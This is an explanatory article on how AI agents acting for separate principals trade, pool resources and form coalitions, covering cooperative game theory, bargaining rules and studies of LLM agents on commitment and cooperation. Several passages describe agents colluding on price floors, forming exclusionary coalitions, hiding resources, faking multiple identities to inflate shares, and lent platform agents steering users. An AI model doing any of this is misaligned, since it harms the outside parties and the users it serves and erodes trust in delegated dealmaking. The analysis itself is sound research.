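# How AI agents acting for different principals form coalitions and trade resources

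## What does it mean for an AI agent to trade or ally for someone else?

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out, often without a person approving each step. Most agents today run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and can use tools such as web browsers and payment services. Agents already search for products, compare offers and negotiate for their users, though they make mistakes. When the other side also uses an agent, the two programs can agree on a deal whose gains and losses fall on people who never read the exchange.

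An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Law and economics have long used the word for the client of a broker or the owner who hires a manager. A *delegated agent* is an AI system with authority to decide and make deals for a principal. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation among several parties, uses the same model in three roles. As an advisor it proposes and the human decides, as a coach it comments on what the human proposes, and as a delegate it decides while the human watches. Because only the delegate has the authority to decide, only it can commit its principal to a bad deal before anyone notices.

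An example with three firms illustrates the other basic terms. Each firm has its own delegated agent. Firm A owns servers but has no electricity to run them. Firms B and C have each bought a block of electricity that they do not need this month, and each could sell its block back to the grid for $20. With one block, A could complete computing work worth $100.

A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it makes no deal. Here it is $0 for A and $20 for B, so a sale at any price between $20 and $100 leaves both firms better off, and the gain to divide is $80. This is a *mixed-motive setting*, one where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, because both agents want a deal but they have opposed interests over the price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most real strategic dealings are of this kind. Outside options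 can also change. If A can use only one block and C's agent offers its block for $30, A's outside option rises to $70, and B's agent can no longer hope for more than $30.

### Trades, pools and alliances

The simplest thing the agents can do is make a one-off trade. A pays B $50 for a block of power, which leaves A $50 and B $30 better off than with their outside options. Once the power and the money have arrived, neither firm owes the other anything.

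A pool requires more coordination. Suppose a customer will pay $300 for a job that needs all of A's servers and both blocks of electricity. No two of the firms can do it, so the agents have to commit the resources to a joint plan that sets when each block flows, who pays if B's supply fails, and what share each firm takes. The firms' outside options are worth $40 in total, so the pool creates a gain of $260. Game theorists have two standard tools for dividing such a gain, the core and the Shapley value, and both start from what smaller groups could earn on their own.

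An alliance against a third party may not create any value. B's and C's agents might agree that neither will sell a block for less than $90. That agreement doesn't put any more servers to use. A either pays more or walks away, and if A walks away, the whole gain from the trade is lost. Economists call this collusion when the parties are supposed to be competing.

The members of a pool or an alliance form a *coalition*, a group of agents that coordinate their actions or pool resources while keeping separate principals. Helping another agent once does not make a coalition. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of language-model agents in long-running coding systems, counts a group as an explicit coalition when its members acknowledge in words an arrangement that extends into the future. For example, one agent proposed "a standing alternation for the rest of this subrun". Some coalitions in the study were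 exclusionary, as when an agent granted a contested slot to a favoured partner although the other contenders had similar requests.

If a single company owned the servers and both blocks, the price of electricity would only be an accounting entry, and the company would lose nothing if one agent gave its block away. An owner might still use several agents because parts of a task have to run in different places at once, because one agent can't handle the whole task, or to have a spare. These agents can get in each other's way, but unlike agents acting for three separate principals, they have no reason to bluff about their outside options or hold out for a larger share.

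### Serving the principal and trusting the counterpart

Every deal between delegated agents depends on two relationships, one of which is between the agent and its principal. The agent has to know what the principal wants and act on it, which *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, treats as the two halves of the alignment problem. Either can go wrong. Principals cannot put all their wishes into words, and agents misread some of the wishes they do express. The difficulty grows with the number of things a principal cares about. Someone selling a house mostly weighs price against speed, whereas a buyer may also care about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else. B's agent has an easier job, like the house seller's, but it should still know that B will need the electricity itself if the month turns cold, which nobody may have thought to mention.

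It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues contrast an agent that users bring with them from site to site with a "bowling-shoe" agent that a platform lends its visitors. The lent agent has better access to the platform's data and tools, but it may steer its user toward whatever suits the platform.

The other relationship is between the agents, and it raises the questions of whether they can agree and whether each can rely on the other's promises. Suppose B's agent promises A a second block next week. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) classes such promises as cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. The problem is worse for AI agents than for people, because an owner can start and shut down agents at will, and an agent that may not exist next week has little reputation to protect.

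Success in one relationship does not ensure success in the other, and sometimes works against it. An agent that serves B without reservation will break its promise to A whenever doing so benefits B. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

### Thirty years of software traders

Computer scientists worked on these problems long before language models. *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995) stated that agents will form a coalition if, and only if, each member gains more by joining than it could before, a condition that much later work relies on. *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) dealt with tasks that one agent cannot do at all, or does less well than a group. The "only if" half of the 1995 condition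 is hard to dispute for self-interested agents, but the "if" half is more optimistic. A, B and C would all gain from the $300 job and could still fail to form a pool, because they cannot agree on shares or do not trust B's supply.

*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports an early test with real people, held at the MIT Media Laboratory on 30 October 1996. The laboratory gave each of 171 symposium visitors three objects and 50 units of play money. Visitors then created agents to buy or sell nine kinds of goods, three of them books. For each agent, the user set a desired price, a worst acceptable price and a strategy for moving from one to the other by the 5 p.m. close. An "anxious" agent moved steadily, while a "greedy" seller held out until near the end. When an agent accepted another's offer, the deal bound both sides. Over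 six hours, 625 agents took part and 510 of them made deals.

The organisers raised that number by adding their own agents before the close to get rid of leftover goods, and by completing deals when one party failed to turn up. Delegation was also only partial, since users made an average of 6.5 changes or deletions each. Some people bought more than they could pay for because no agent had data on what its owner's other agents were spending. Chavez and colleagues had already simplified the agents after early tests suggested that people disliked handing a sale to software whose behaviour they could not predict. They concluded that users' trust would limit such agents more than AI technology would. That was a bold conclusion in 1996, based on trades in play money, but the worry about trust has lasted.

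Books were a favourite test case. In the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *COALA* project, agents grouped students who needed the same course books into coalitions that would buy together. Vassileva, Breban and Horsch, in *Agent Reasoning Mechanism for Long-term Coalitions Based on Decision Making and Trust*, designed book-trading agents whose coalitions would outlast a single purchase. Customers got a fixed discount from vendors in their coalition, and vendors got regular customers. Each agent kept a trust score between −1 and 1 for every agent it had dealt with, and updated it after each deal:

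new trust = (1 − d) × latest experience + d × old trust

Here d, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. With d = 0.8, a partner with a trust score of 0.5 who delivers a very bad deal (−1) drops to 0.2, and a second such deal lowers the score to −0.04. An agent could then, for example, join the coalition whose members had the highest total trust. In simulation, the system settled into an equilibrium and the agents' gains rose over time. But agents gave up nothing by joining or leaving a coalition, and they always accepted invitations to start a new one, so the design left out much of what makes alliances difficult.

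Gerber and Klusch's *DCF-S* deals with coalitions on the open internet, where partners come and go and users change their tasks halfway through. Each coalition has a lead agent that negotiates for the members and keeps simulating alternative coalitions in case a better one becomes available.

All these programs traded because their designers had written the trading rules into them. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents could learn to barter by trial and error. Its simulated world, Fruit Market, has five apple farmers and five banana farmers. An apple farmer at a ripe apple tree always harvests, but at a banana tree the chance is only 5% per time step. Yet an apple farmer earns 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. Banana farmers face the reverse, so both groups can gain by trading.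 The agents learned to trade, and where prices differed between regions, some became merchants who bought fruit where prices were low and sold it where they were high.

The agents managed to trade only because the environment automatically and simultaneously exchanged their fruit when two nearby agents had posted compatible offers. When agents could transfer fruit only by dropping it or giving it away, trade did not emerge, since handing over an apple earns nothing until others have learned to hand something back. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic swap stands in for the property rules and institutions that let people trade safely. Their agents also had no principals, and each pursued points for itself.

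Language models, by contrast, have learned from a great deal of human writing about bargains, contracts and alliances, and can negotiate in plain language with a counterpart they have never met. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), four players, either all AI or three AI and one human, fight over territories on a map and can make non-binding agreements. Anthropic's Project Deal is closer to the 1996 experiment, with language-model agents trading on behalf of people.

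### Why economists expect more delegated trade

The economic case rests on an idea Ronald Coase published in 1937, that using a market has costs. Traders have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side complies. A deal goes ahead only if the gain exceeds these transaction costs. Suppose A and B together stand to gain $80 from a deal, but each would spend $50 of staff time on finding the other and agreeing terms. The total cost of $100 exceeds the gain, so the servers stay idle. If agents do the same work for $1 a side, A and B have $78 left to share.

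Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce these costs. An agent can request and compare many quotes at once. It can also bargain for longer than a person would, because it is limited by computing power rather than attention. In their example, an agent starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Cheaper contracts and identity checks would make small or unusual deals worthwhile. They expect agents to be adopted first where people already pay intermediaries or rely on large matching platforms, as in housing and job search.

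The main limit of the argument is that a deal that is easy to make need not be good for the principal or for everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an agent can write a tailored cover letter almost for free, each applicant has reason to send many more, which raises employers' screening costs and makes it harder for them to pick the right person. Private and common benefit can also diverge wherever agents harm outsiders, serve their principals imperfectly or know things the other side does not. Shahidi and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether people gain overall. Easier dealmaking also does not favour honest trade over collusion, since B's and C's agents can agree on a floor price as easily as either can sell to A.

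A platform can also prevent an agent from acting for its user by denying it access. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a bargain between a user, the user's agent and the platform that hosts the user's account. If the platform controls access, it can block the agent when talks fail, and the user and agent lose the value of automation. If the user has a protected right to delegate, the user and agent can carry on without the platform's consent. The legal rule changes what each side can expect if talks fail, and therefore how they divide the gain, even though the technology is the same. This fits the view of Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that the outcome of such an economy depends on choices people can still make about agents and institutions.

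### How researchers frame the dangers

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents have the same goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

Agents with the same goal can still fail through *miscoordination*. To show this, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose conventions that would clash, so the results show how miscoordination can happen but are little evidence of how often it would happen on a road.

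They use *conflict* to mean failed cooperation between agents with different goals. The term covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. If A's agent refuses to pay more than $40, B's refuses to take less than $60, and both walk away, that is conflict, even though neither attacked the other. *Collusion* is cooperation where we wanted competition, such as the floor price between B and C.

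The report lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Three bear directly on trade and alliances: private information (B's agent can hide that its outside option is only $20), difficulty making credible commitments, and selection pressures, as when users favour whichever agent drives the hardest bargain. The other four are network effects, unstable feedback between adapting systems, goals or abilities that appear only in the group as a whole, and new security weaknesses.

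Hammond and colleagues describe what could go wrong, and say they leave the benefits of multi-agent systems almost entirely aside. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a similar category, and one comment it records describes multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a separate risk. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from what the agents are trying to achieve.

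## When does pooling resources pay, and how is the gain divided?

Pooling resources is worthwhile when agents can earn more together than apart, after subtracting the cost of setting up the pool. But each member, and each smaller group of members, will compare its share with what it could earn elsewhere. Cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics, studies these comparisons. It assumes that agents who agree on a plan will carry it out, so it does not address what makes their agreements binding.

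In a simpler version of the three-firm example, one unit of computing plus one unit of electricity produces work worth $10, and neither is worth anything without the other. A holds 6 units of computing, and B and C hold 4 units of electricity each, so without a deal all three get nothing.

### What each group can earn

A *characteristic function*, v, gives the total value that each possible coalition can secure by itself. In the example:

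v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0; v(BC) = 0; v(AB) = v(AC) = 40; v(ABC) = 60

A and one supplier can match 4 units of each resource. All three can match 6, with 2 units of electricity left over. B and C gain nothing by pooling only with each other, because neither has the resource the other lacks.

The function is *superadditive* if any two separate groups, S and T, earn at least as much merged as apart: v(S and T together) ≥ v(S) + v(T). The example is superadditive because it ignores the cost of organising. C adds $20 to what A and B can earn, so the three-way pool is best only if bringing C in costs less than $20. Software agents can make larger pools worthwhile by lowering transaction costs.

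The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, spelled out two assumptions behind describing each coalition S by a single number, v(S). The first is that members can pay one another in something like money. The second is that outsiders can carry out their worst threats without doing great harm to themselves. Otherwise v(S), which is what S can win whatever outsiders do, will be too low.

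### Divisions that no group would reject

The *core* is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. If x_A, x_B and x_C are the three shares, a division is in the core when

x_A + x_B + x_C = v(ABC), and the shares of the members of every coalition S add up to at least v(S).

A and B can earn 40 without C, so they must receive at least 40 between them. That leaves at most 20 of the total 60 for C. A and C can also earn 40 without B, so B gets at most 20. A therefore gets at least 20 and possibly the whole 60. The division (30, 25, 5), listing A's share first, is outside the core because it gives A and C only 35 between them. They could drop B and take, say, 33 and 7.

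*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats the core as a prediction that a division outside it should not last where players are free to form any group. The prediction can be vague, and here it allows A anything from a third of the gain to all of it. In other cases it is exact. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) takes an example from earlier work in which the three pairs can earn 90, 80 and 70 and all three players together can earn 120. The only division in the core is (50, 40, 30), and if the three together could earn even one unit less, the core would be empty.

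### Pricing resources by their scarcity

One way to choose a point in the core is to put a price on each resource and pay agents for what they bring. The pool has 8 units of electricity but only 6 of computing, so another unit of computing would raise its earnings by $10, while another unit of electricity would add nothing. Computing is therefore priced at $10 a unit and electricity at zero, which gives the division (60, 0, 0).

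These prices come from a linear program, a problem in which one maximises a sum subject to limits that are also sums. If q is the amount of work done, the pool's problem is

maximise 10q, subject to q ≤ 6 (computing) and q ≤ 8 (electricity).

Every linear program has a twin, called its *dual*. Here the dual looks for the lowest total valuation of the resources at which no product is worth more than its ingredients. With p as the price of computing and r as the price of electricity:

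minimise 6p + 8r, subject to p + r ≥ 10, with neither price below zero.

The solution is p = 10 and r = 0, which gives a minimum of 60, the same as the maximum of the first problem. This equality holds for linear programs in general.

A *linear production game* extends the example to any number of resources, products and agents. Each coalition pools what its members hold and makes the most profitable mix of products. In 1975 Guillermo Owen proved that such a game always has a non-empty core, and that paying members for their resources at the full pool's scarcity prices gives a division in it. These payments add up to exactly what the full pool earns. Any smaller group uses the same recipes, so its dual problem has the same price constraints, and the full pool's prices are permissible for it too. The group's own earnings equal the lowest valuation of its resources at permissible prices, so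 it can't earn more by leaving than its members already receive.

With this result, agents that pool servers, power, storage or bandwidth don't have to examine every possible breakaway group, because one calculation for the whole pool produces a division that no group can beat by leaving. The result holds only if resources and jobs are divisible and output grows in proportion to inputs.

B and C get nothing under this division, even though the pool cannot work without what they supply. In the three-agent pool they could hope for up to 20 each, but not once the market doubles. Suppose there are two agents like A and four suppliers. The total is now 120, limited by 12 units of computing. The two computing owners can earn the full 120 with any three of the suppliers, so the one they leave out has no claim to a share. Since they could leave out any of the four, every core division pays every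 supplier zero. Economists have proved a general version of this for trading economies. Serrano explains that as the number of traders grows, the core shrinks towards the divisions that competitive prices produce. If agents make it easy to find and compare every supplier, owners of whatever is in surplus should expect less room to bargain too.

### Paying each member's average contribution

The *Shapley value* bases each agent's share on the value it adds to the pool. If agents join one at a time, the value each one adds can depend on the order, so the Shapley value gives each agent the average of what it adds across all possible orders, of which there are six for three agents.

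| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same agents come before agent i. With n agents in all, and |S| the number in coalition S, the share of i is

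the sum, over every coalition S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i then adds.

Shapley showed that his rule, now called the Shapley value, is the only way to divide the full value that meets three conditions. An agent that never adds more than it could earn alone gets only that amount. Two agents that add the same amount to any coalition they join get equal shares. And if the agents play two separate games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each. The first two conditions are easy to accept as fair, but Airiau considers the third harder to justify in some cases because it assumes that the two games don't affect each other.

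In the example, the Shapley value lies inside the core, so it is stable as well as fair in this sense. In some other games, the Shapley value falls outside the core even though the core is non-empty.

The Shapley value gives the holder of a plentiful resource more than scarcity prices would. Shapley illustrated this with gloves, where a left and a right glove together are worth $1 and a single glove is worth nothing. With eight owners of right gloves and seven of left gloves, competition would drive the price of a right glove to zero. The Shapley value gives each right-glove owner 34 cents and each left-glove owner 61 cents. With eight right gloves and one left glove, each right-glove owner gets 1.4 cents. As the market grows, the Shapley value approaches the all-or-nothing competitive result.

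That convergence requires many traders on both sides. In another of Shapley's examples, with one landlord and many peasants, the landlord's share is the average of what the land would yield with no peasants, one peasant, two, and so on up to all of them. By the same calculation, A's Shapley value would be 36.7 if eight suppliers each held one unit of electricity, up from 33.3 with two suppliers. Even if the eight units were spread over a vast number of tiny suppliers, A's value would only approach 37.5, far below the 60 A gets from scarcity prices. The two methods can therefore give a large owner of computing very different shares when it deals with many small partners, and the agents have to agree on a method before they can agree on shares.

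### Bargaining in pairs, and allying first

When only two parties bargain, the usual starting point is a rule from 1950. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, analysed a bargain in terms of how much each side values every possible agreement, and how well off it would be without one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

maximise (u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

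Here u is what a party gets from the deal and d is its outside option. The product follows from four conditions: the parties leave no joint gain unused; parties in identical positions get identical results; changing the units used to measure a party's satisfaction doesn't change the outcome; and removing options the parties would not have chosen doesn't change it either.

If both sides value each dollar equally, the rule gives each its outside option plus half the gain. A and B alone would split their 40 equally, getting 20 each. Outside options can change the split a lot. Suppose B and C negotiate with A as one party over the full 60. If neither side has an outside option, each gets 30. If A could rent out its computing elsewhere for 20, only 40 would be left to share, so A would get 40 and B and C together would get 20.

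The split also depends on how urgently each side needs the money. Suppose the suppliers need some cash right away, so the first dollars mean much more to them than later ones. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the Nash solution gives A 40 and the suppliers 20, although neither side has an outside option. An agent that reveals how badly its principal needs a deal can cost that principal a third of what it would get from an even split.

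To apply the rule to three parties, we multiply their three gains, which gives 20 each. But this version accounts only for what happens if there is no deal at all, not for A's option to work with either supplier alone. The result is on the edge of the core, at the point best for B and C.

B and C therefore have a reason to form an alliance inside the larger pool. If they bargain as a single party, that party and A are both indispensable, and the Shapley value and the Nash solution both give 30 to A and 30 to the alliance. B and C received a total of 26.7 when they bargained separately.

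| Method of division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity prices | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, three separate agents | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Shapley value, B and C as a bloc | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Nash solution for three parties | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The split inside the bloc follows from a variant of the Shapley value in which allied members always join one right after another. Airiau calls such alliances *a priori unions*, whose members are willing to work with everyone but negotiate their pay together. The union produces nothing extra, but it raises B's and C's shares by $1.70 each because A can no longer replace one with the other. If the alternative was a price war that drove the price of electricity towards zero, the union is worth up to $30 to them.

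Allying doesn't always help. If a $60 job needs all three agents, A, B and C, each can veto it, and the Shapley value gives each $20. If B and C merge, only two parties hold vetoes, so B and C together get $30 instead of $40. Agents gain by allying when they can replace one another, but lose when every agent is indispensable.

A bloc can also hold back supply. In the glove market with eight right gloves and seven left, Shapley noted that the right-glove owners might choose two among them to withdraw. Only six right gloves would then face seven left ones, and at competitive prices the right-glove side would take all $6 from the six pairs, or 75 cents for each of the eight owners if they shared it. The market would make one pair fewer, and this kind of harm to others is why cartels are a worry.

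### When every division can be overturned

Some games have an empty core. Suppose any two of the three agents can seize a prize of $60 by outvoting the third. Then v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 60. A stable division would have to give each pair at least $60, or at least $180 across the three pairs. That sum counts each agent twice, so the three shares would have to total at least $90, which is more than the $60 available.

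Alliances in such a game form and break in a cycle. A and B agree on 30 each. C, left with nothing, offers B 35 and keeps 25. A then offers C 30 and keeps 30. B, now left out, offers A 35 and keeps 25. Every deal leaves some agent with little or nothing, and that agent can always outbid the current arrangement. Even agents that calculated perfectly and bore no spite would find no division to settle on.

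The core can also be empty without seizure. Suppose three agents each own one server, and there is a single $60 job that needs exactly two servers. Any pair can do the job while the third server sits idle, so the payoffs are the same as in the vote and the core is again empty. This is why divisibility mattered for linear production games. If large jobs can't be divided, even a productive pool may have no stable division of the gain.

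Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the exact test for an empty core in the 1960s. In this test, agents divide their time among coalitions, with each agent's shares adding up to one. The core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable yields more than everyone working together. In the voting game, each pair could form half the time and earn ½ × 60, for a total of 90. This is more than the 60 that all the agents earn together, so the core is empty. In the computing example, the same timetable yields only ½ × (40 + 40 + 0) = 40, and no other timetable yields more than 60, so the core is non-empty.

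Agents can still divide the prize fairly. The Shapley value gives each of the three $20, but any two would do better by leaving and splitting the full $60. There are two ways to make them stay. The first is to add a bonus that is paid only if all three cooperate. A bonus of $30 makes a split of $30 each stable. Researchers call the smallest sufficient bonus the *cost of stability*. The second is to make leaving expensive. If a pair that leaves has to spend $20 on finding new terms, it can secure only $40, the same as its members get from an equal three-way split.

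The second remedy creates a problem for fast agents. Some human alliances may last simply because renegotiating is tiresome. If software cuts the cost of a new deal to a few cents, it removes the friction that kept an otherwise unstable division in place. The lower dealmaking costs that make the three-way computing pool worthwhile would also let alliances in the voting game change more often. Quick negotiation helps agents find a stable division if one exists, but if none does, they need a rule or contract that limits switching.

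### Too many possible groupings

With more agents, even listing the options becomes difficult. Three agents have 7 possible coalitions and can sort themselves into groups in 5 ways. Ten agents can do so in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion.

Computer scientists call the search for the grouping with the highest total value *coalition structure generation*. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest exact method. For selected coalition sizes, it checks whether splitting each coalition in two would raise the total value. It also sorts groupings by the sizes of their coalitions. Four agents, for instance, can form two pairs, or a group of three and a single agent. For each combination of sizes, the method adds up the best values found for those sizes. This total is the most that any such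 grouping could be worth, so if it is no higher than the value of the best grouping found so far, the method discards every grouping with those sizes. In the worst case, it took 1.0 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, while an older method took 3.7 and 24.7 seconds.

But the worst-case time still grows as 3 to the power n, so each extra agent roughly triples it. At that rate, solving the problem for 30 agents would take about 14 hours, and for 40 agents nearly a century. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six more agents in the same time.

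Giving up the guarantee of the best answer helps far more. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) report in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* that the fastest exact methods can handle 30 to 40 agents. Their own program, SALDAE, can handle thousands. It searches from several groupings at once, splitting one group or merging two at each step and usually choosing the most valuable option. Whenever it finds a new best grouping, it also checks the groupings between that one and the previous best. On small problems with one common pattern of values, it found the true optimum in 91% of cases, compared with 7% and 5% for two rival methods. Nobody can compute the true optimum for hundreds of agents, so the researchers could only compare the programs with one another at that scale.

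These programs assume that the value of every coalition is known and that the aim is the highest total. Agents with separate principals also have to agree on shares. In general, no fast method is known even for checking whether a proposed division is in the core. The Shapley value for 20 agents averages over more than two quintillion orders of joining, though a random sample of orders gives a good estimate. If an agent joins or leaves, the calculation may have to start again. Airiau lists this among the unsolved problems of open systems.

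Speed helps agents form coalitions, provided they accept a good grouping instead of the best one, but the structure of the problem helps more. When resources are divisible and the recipes for using them are known, agents can find a stable division by solving one linear program, regardless of how many members the pool has.

### When partners matter

So far an agent has cared only about how much money it gets. Some principals also care whom they work with. B's owner may refuse to supply a competitor, or a hospital may be unable to share records with partners in certain countries. In a *hedonic game*, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and doesn't care how the others are grouped. Members can't pay an agent to accept partners it dislikes. If B would accept C for an extra $5, the pool could pay B, and the earlier methods would apply.

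Preferences can cycle just as offers do. Suppose A prefers B as a partner, B prefers C, and C prefers A, and each would rather work in a pair than alone or as a trio. If A and B pair up, B leaves for C, who is alone. C then leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B, so no grouping is stable. A stable grouping does exist if all agents rank the possible groups in the same order, for example by a shared reliability score. The best group forms first, then the best group among the remaining agents.

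Stability also depends on who has to consent to a move. A grouping is *Nash-stable* if no agent wants to switch to another group or work alone. It is *individually stable* if every switch an agent wants would make someone in the new group worse off. It is *contractually individually stable* if every such switch would make someone in either the new group or the old one worse off. Stricter consent rules make more groupings stable, but they can also keep an agent in a group it wants to leave.

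Fast agents can ease part of this problem by screening thousands of possible partners against a principal's conditions, which no human team would do for a small contract. But they cannot remove a cycle in the preferences, and a principal may not have told its agent about every partner it would object to.

### When outsiders can change the value

A characteristic function gives each coalition one value, regardless of how outsiders organise themselves. This is often wrong, because two groups may draw on the same resource or sell to the same customers. Airiau gives the example of a small company that survives among other small companies but struggles once some of its rivals join forces. A *partition function* instead gives a coalition a separate value for each way the others might group themselves.

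This changes what members can demand. Suppose A and B leave C out and expect to earn 40. C then sells its electricity to a rival computing firm, which undercuts them, and the price of their work falls from $10 to $8 a unit, so they earn only 32. If A and B foresee this, C can demand as much as 28 of the 60, instead of 20. Whether a division is stable now depends on what each group believes the others would do after a split, and the agents may disagree about that.

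The case for the largest pool is also weaker when a group's value depends on outsiders. Even if any two groups gain by merging, putting everyone in one group may not give the highest total, because each merger may harm outsiders by more than the partners gain. This dependence also removes a guarantee that some search programs otherwise offer, that they will find a result within a known distance of the best after searching only part of the options.

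Faster agents could simulate more possible reactions before making a deal, but their rivals would also react faster. If C's agent can sign with the other computing firm within minutes, A and B may earn the higher price only briefly.

### When members hide what they hold

All these methods depend on knowing who has what, and members may gain by lying about it. Suppose the pool pays scarcity prices and C reports only 1 of its 4 units of electricity. The pool then appears to have 5 units of electricity for 6 of computing, so electricity becomes the scarce resource at $10 a unit and the price of computing falls to zero. C earns $10 instead of nothing, B earns $40 instead of nothing, A earns nothing instead of $60, and the pool produces $10 less.

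The Shapley value removes C's incentive to hide electricity, provided C has no other use for the hidden units. It bases C's share on how much C adds, and C can never add more by contributing less electricity. Hiding 3 units would cut C's share from 13.3 to 5.

But an agent can exploit the Shapley value in a different way, by posing as several agents. In the earlier example, the indivisible job needs all three agents and pays each of them $20. If B splits its electricity between two accounts, the job seems to need four agents. Each gets $15, so B collects $30. Under scarcity prices, the second account would not earn B more, because the pool pays per unit, not per member. Airiau reports the same dilemma from research on agents with different skills. Paying for skills instead of for agents defeats false names and secret mergers, but gives agents a reason to hide skills.

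Repeated dealings partly protect the pool. Researchers have designed agents that start with a guess about each partner's abilities and update it after seeing what their joint work produces. Agents that deal every minute can learn much faster than companies that sign a contract once a year. But a supplier that always holds back the same three units looks exactly like one that doesn't have them, and software can open a second account far more easily than a power company can. The pool needs a meter on C's supply to catch the first trick and a check on who owns B's accounts to catch the second.

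## What makes an agreement between agents binding?

In many profitable deals, one side must spend money before the other side delivers. Suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a machine to one customer's needs, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000 but adds no value for anyone else. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer only $1,000 for the adaptation. The supplier loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A supplier that foresees this won't adapt the machine, and the two firms miss a joint gain of $4,000. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. It arises because the customer can't make a believable promise to pay more later, and the same inability to make believable promises is a common explanation of wars.

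Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested current AI agents on this problem in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played supplier and customer in one-off deals and were told to maximise their principals' profit. The customer could see whether the supplier had adapted the machine, but no court could verify it, so a contract could not make payment depend on the adaptation.

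One remedy is an option, which gives the customer the right to buy at $15,000. The customer will use it only if the machine is worth more than that, so the supplier has to adapt the machine to make the sale. The supplier then earns $7,000 after costs. But if the customer is allowed to let the option lapse and then make a final offer, it can go back to offering $1,000. The table compares the agents with people who played the same game for euros in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

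| Contract | Human pairs that invested | AI pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option with renegotiation | 67.2% | 0% |

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a price in a contract affects what people feel entitled to, even if the other side can avoid paying it. A human supplier might turn down an insulting offer out of anger, and a customer who expects that will offer more. But when Yao and colleagues separately tested 768 AI suppliers whose machines were already adapted, all of them accepted offers of half the cost or less. Investment hardly changed when the researchers dropped the instruction to maximise profit. The agents could not send each other free-form messages or haggle over several rounds, so the study does not show whether persuasion would have helped.

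The right contract also depends on who makes the final offer. When the supplier made it and there was no contract, every supplier adapted the machine, because it could then charge nearly $22,000. With the renegotiable option, none did, because the customer could insist on buying the adapted machine at $15,000. That would leave the supplier $7,000, less than the almost $10,000 it could get for the unadapted machine.

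Only the ban on renegotiation protected the investment when the customer made the offer. Once the option has lapsed, however, both firms would rather agree on some price than have no sale, so both want to ignore the ban. It therefore has to be enforced by something other than the two firms' wishes.

### Why reputation protects agents less than people

People often keep promises because they want to do business again. This works less well for agents that an owner can shut down. An owner can also retire an agent with a bad record and open a new account under another name. Copies of one model may work for thousands of principals with different instructions, so one copy's honesty is weak evidence that another will be honest.

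Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. They used four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if all cooperate. Six language models played them, each trying to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 means that everyone acts selfishly and 1 that everyone cooperates, the models scored 0.07 with no support. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

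| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| New partners each round, with full histories | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with short histories | 0.32 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Enforced payments between players | 0.80 |

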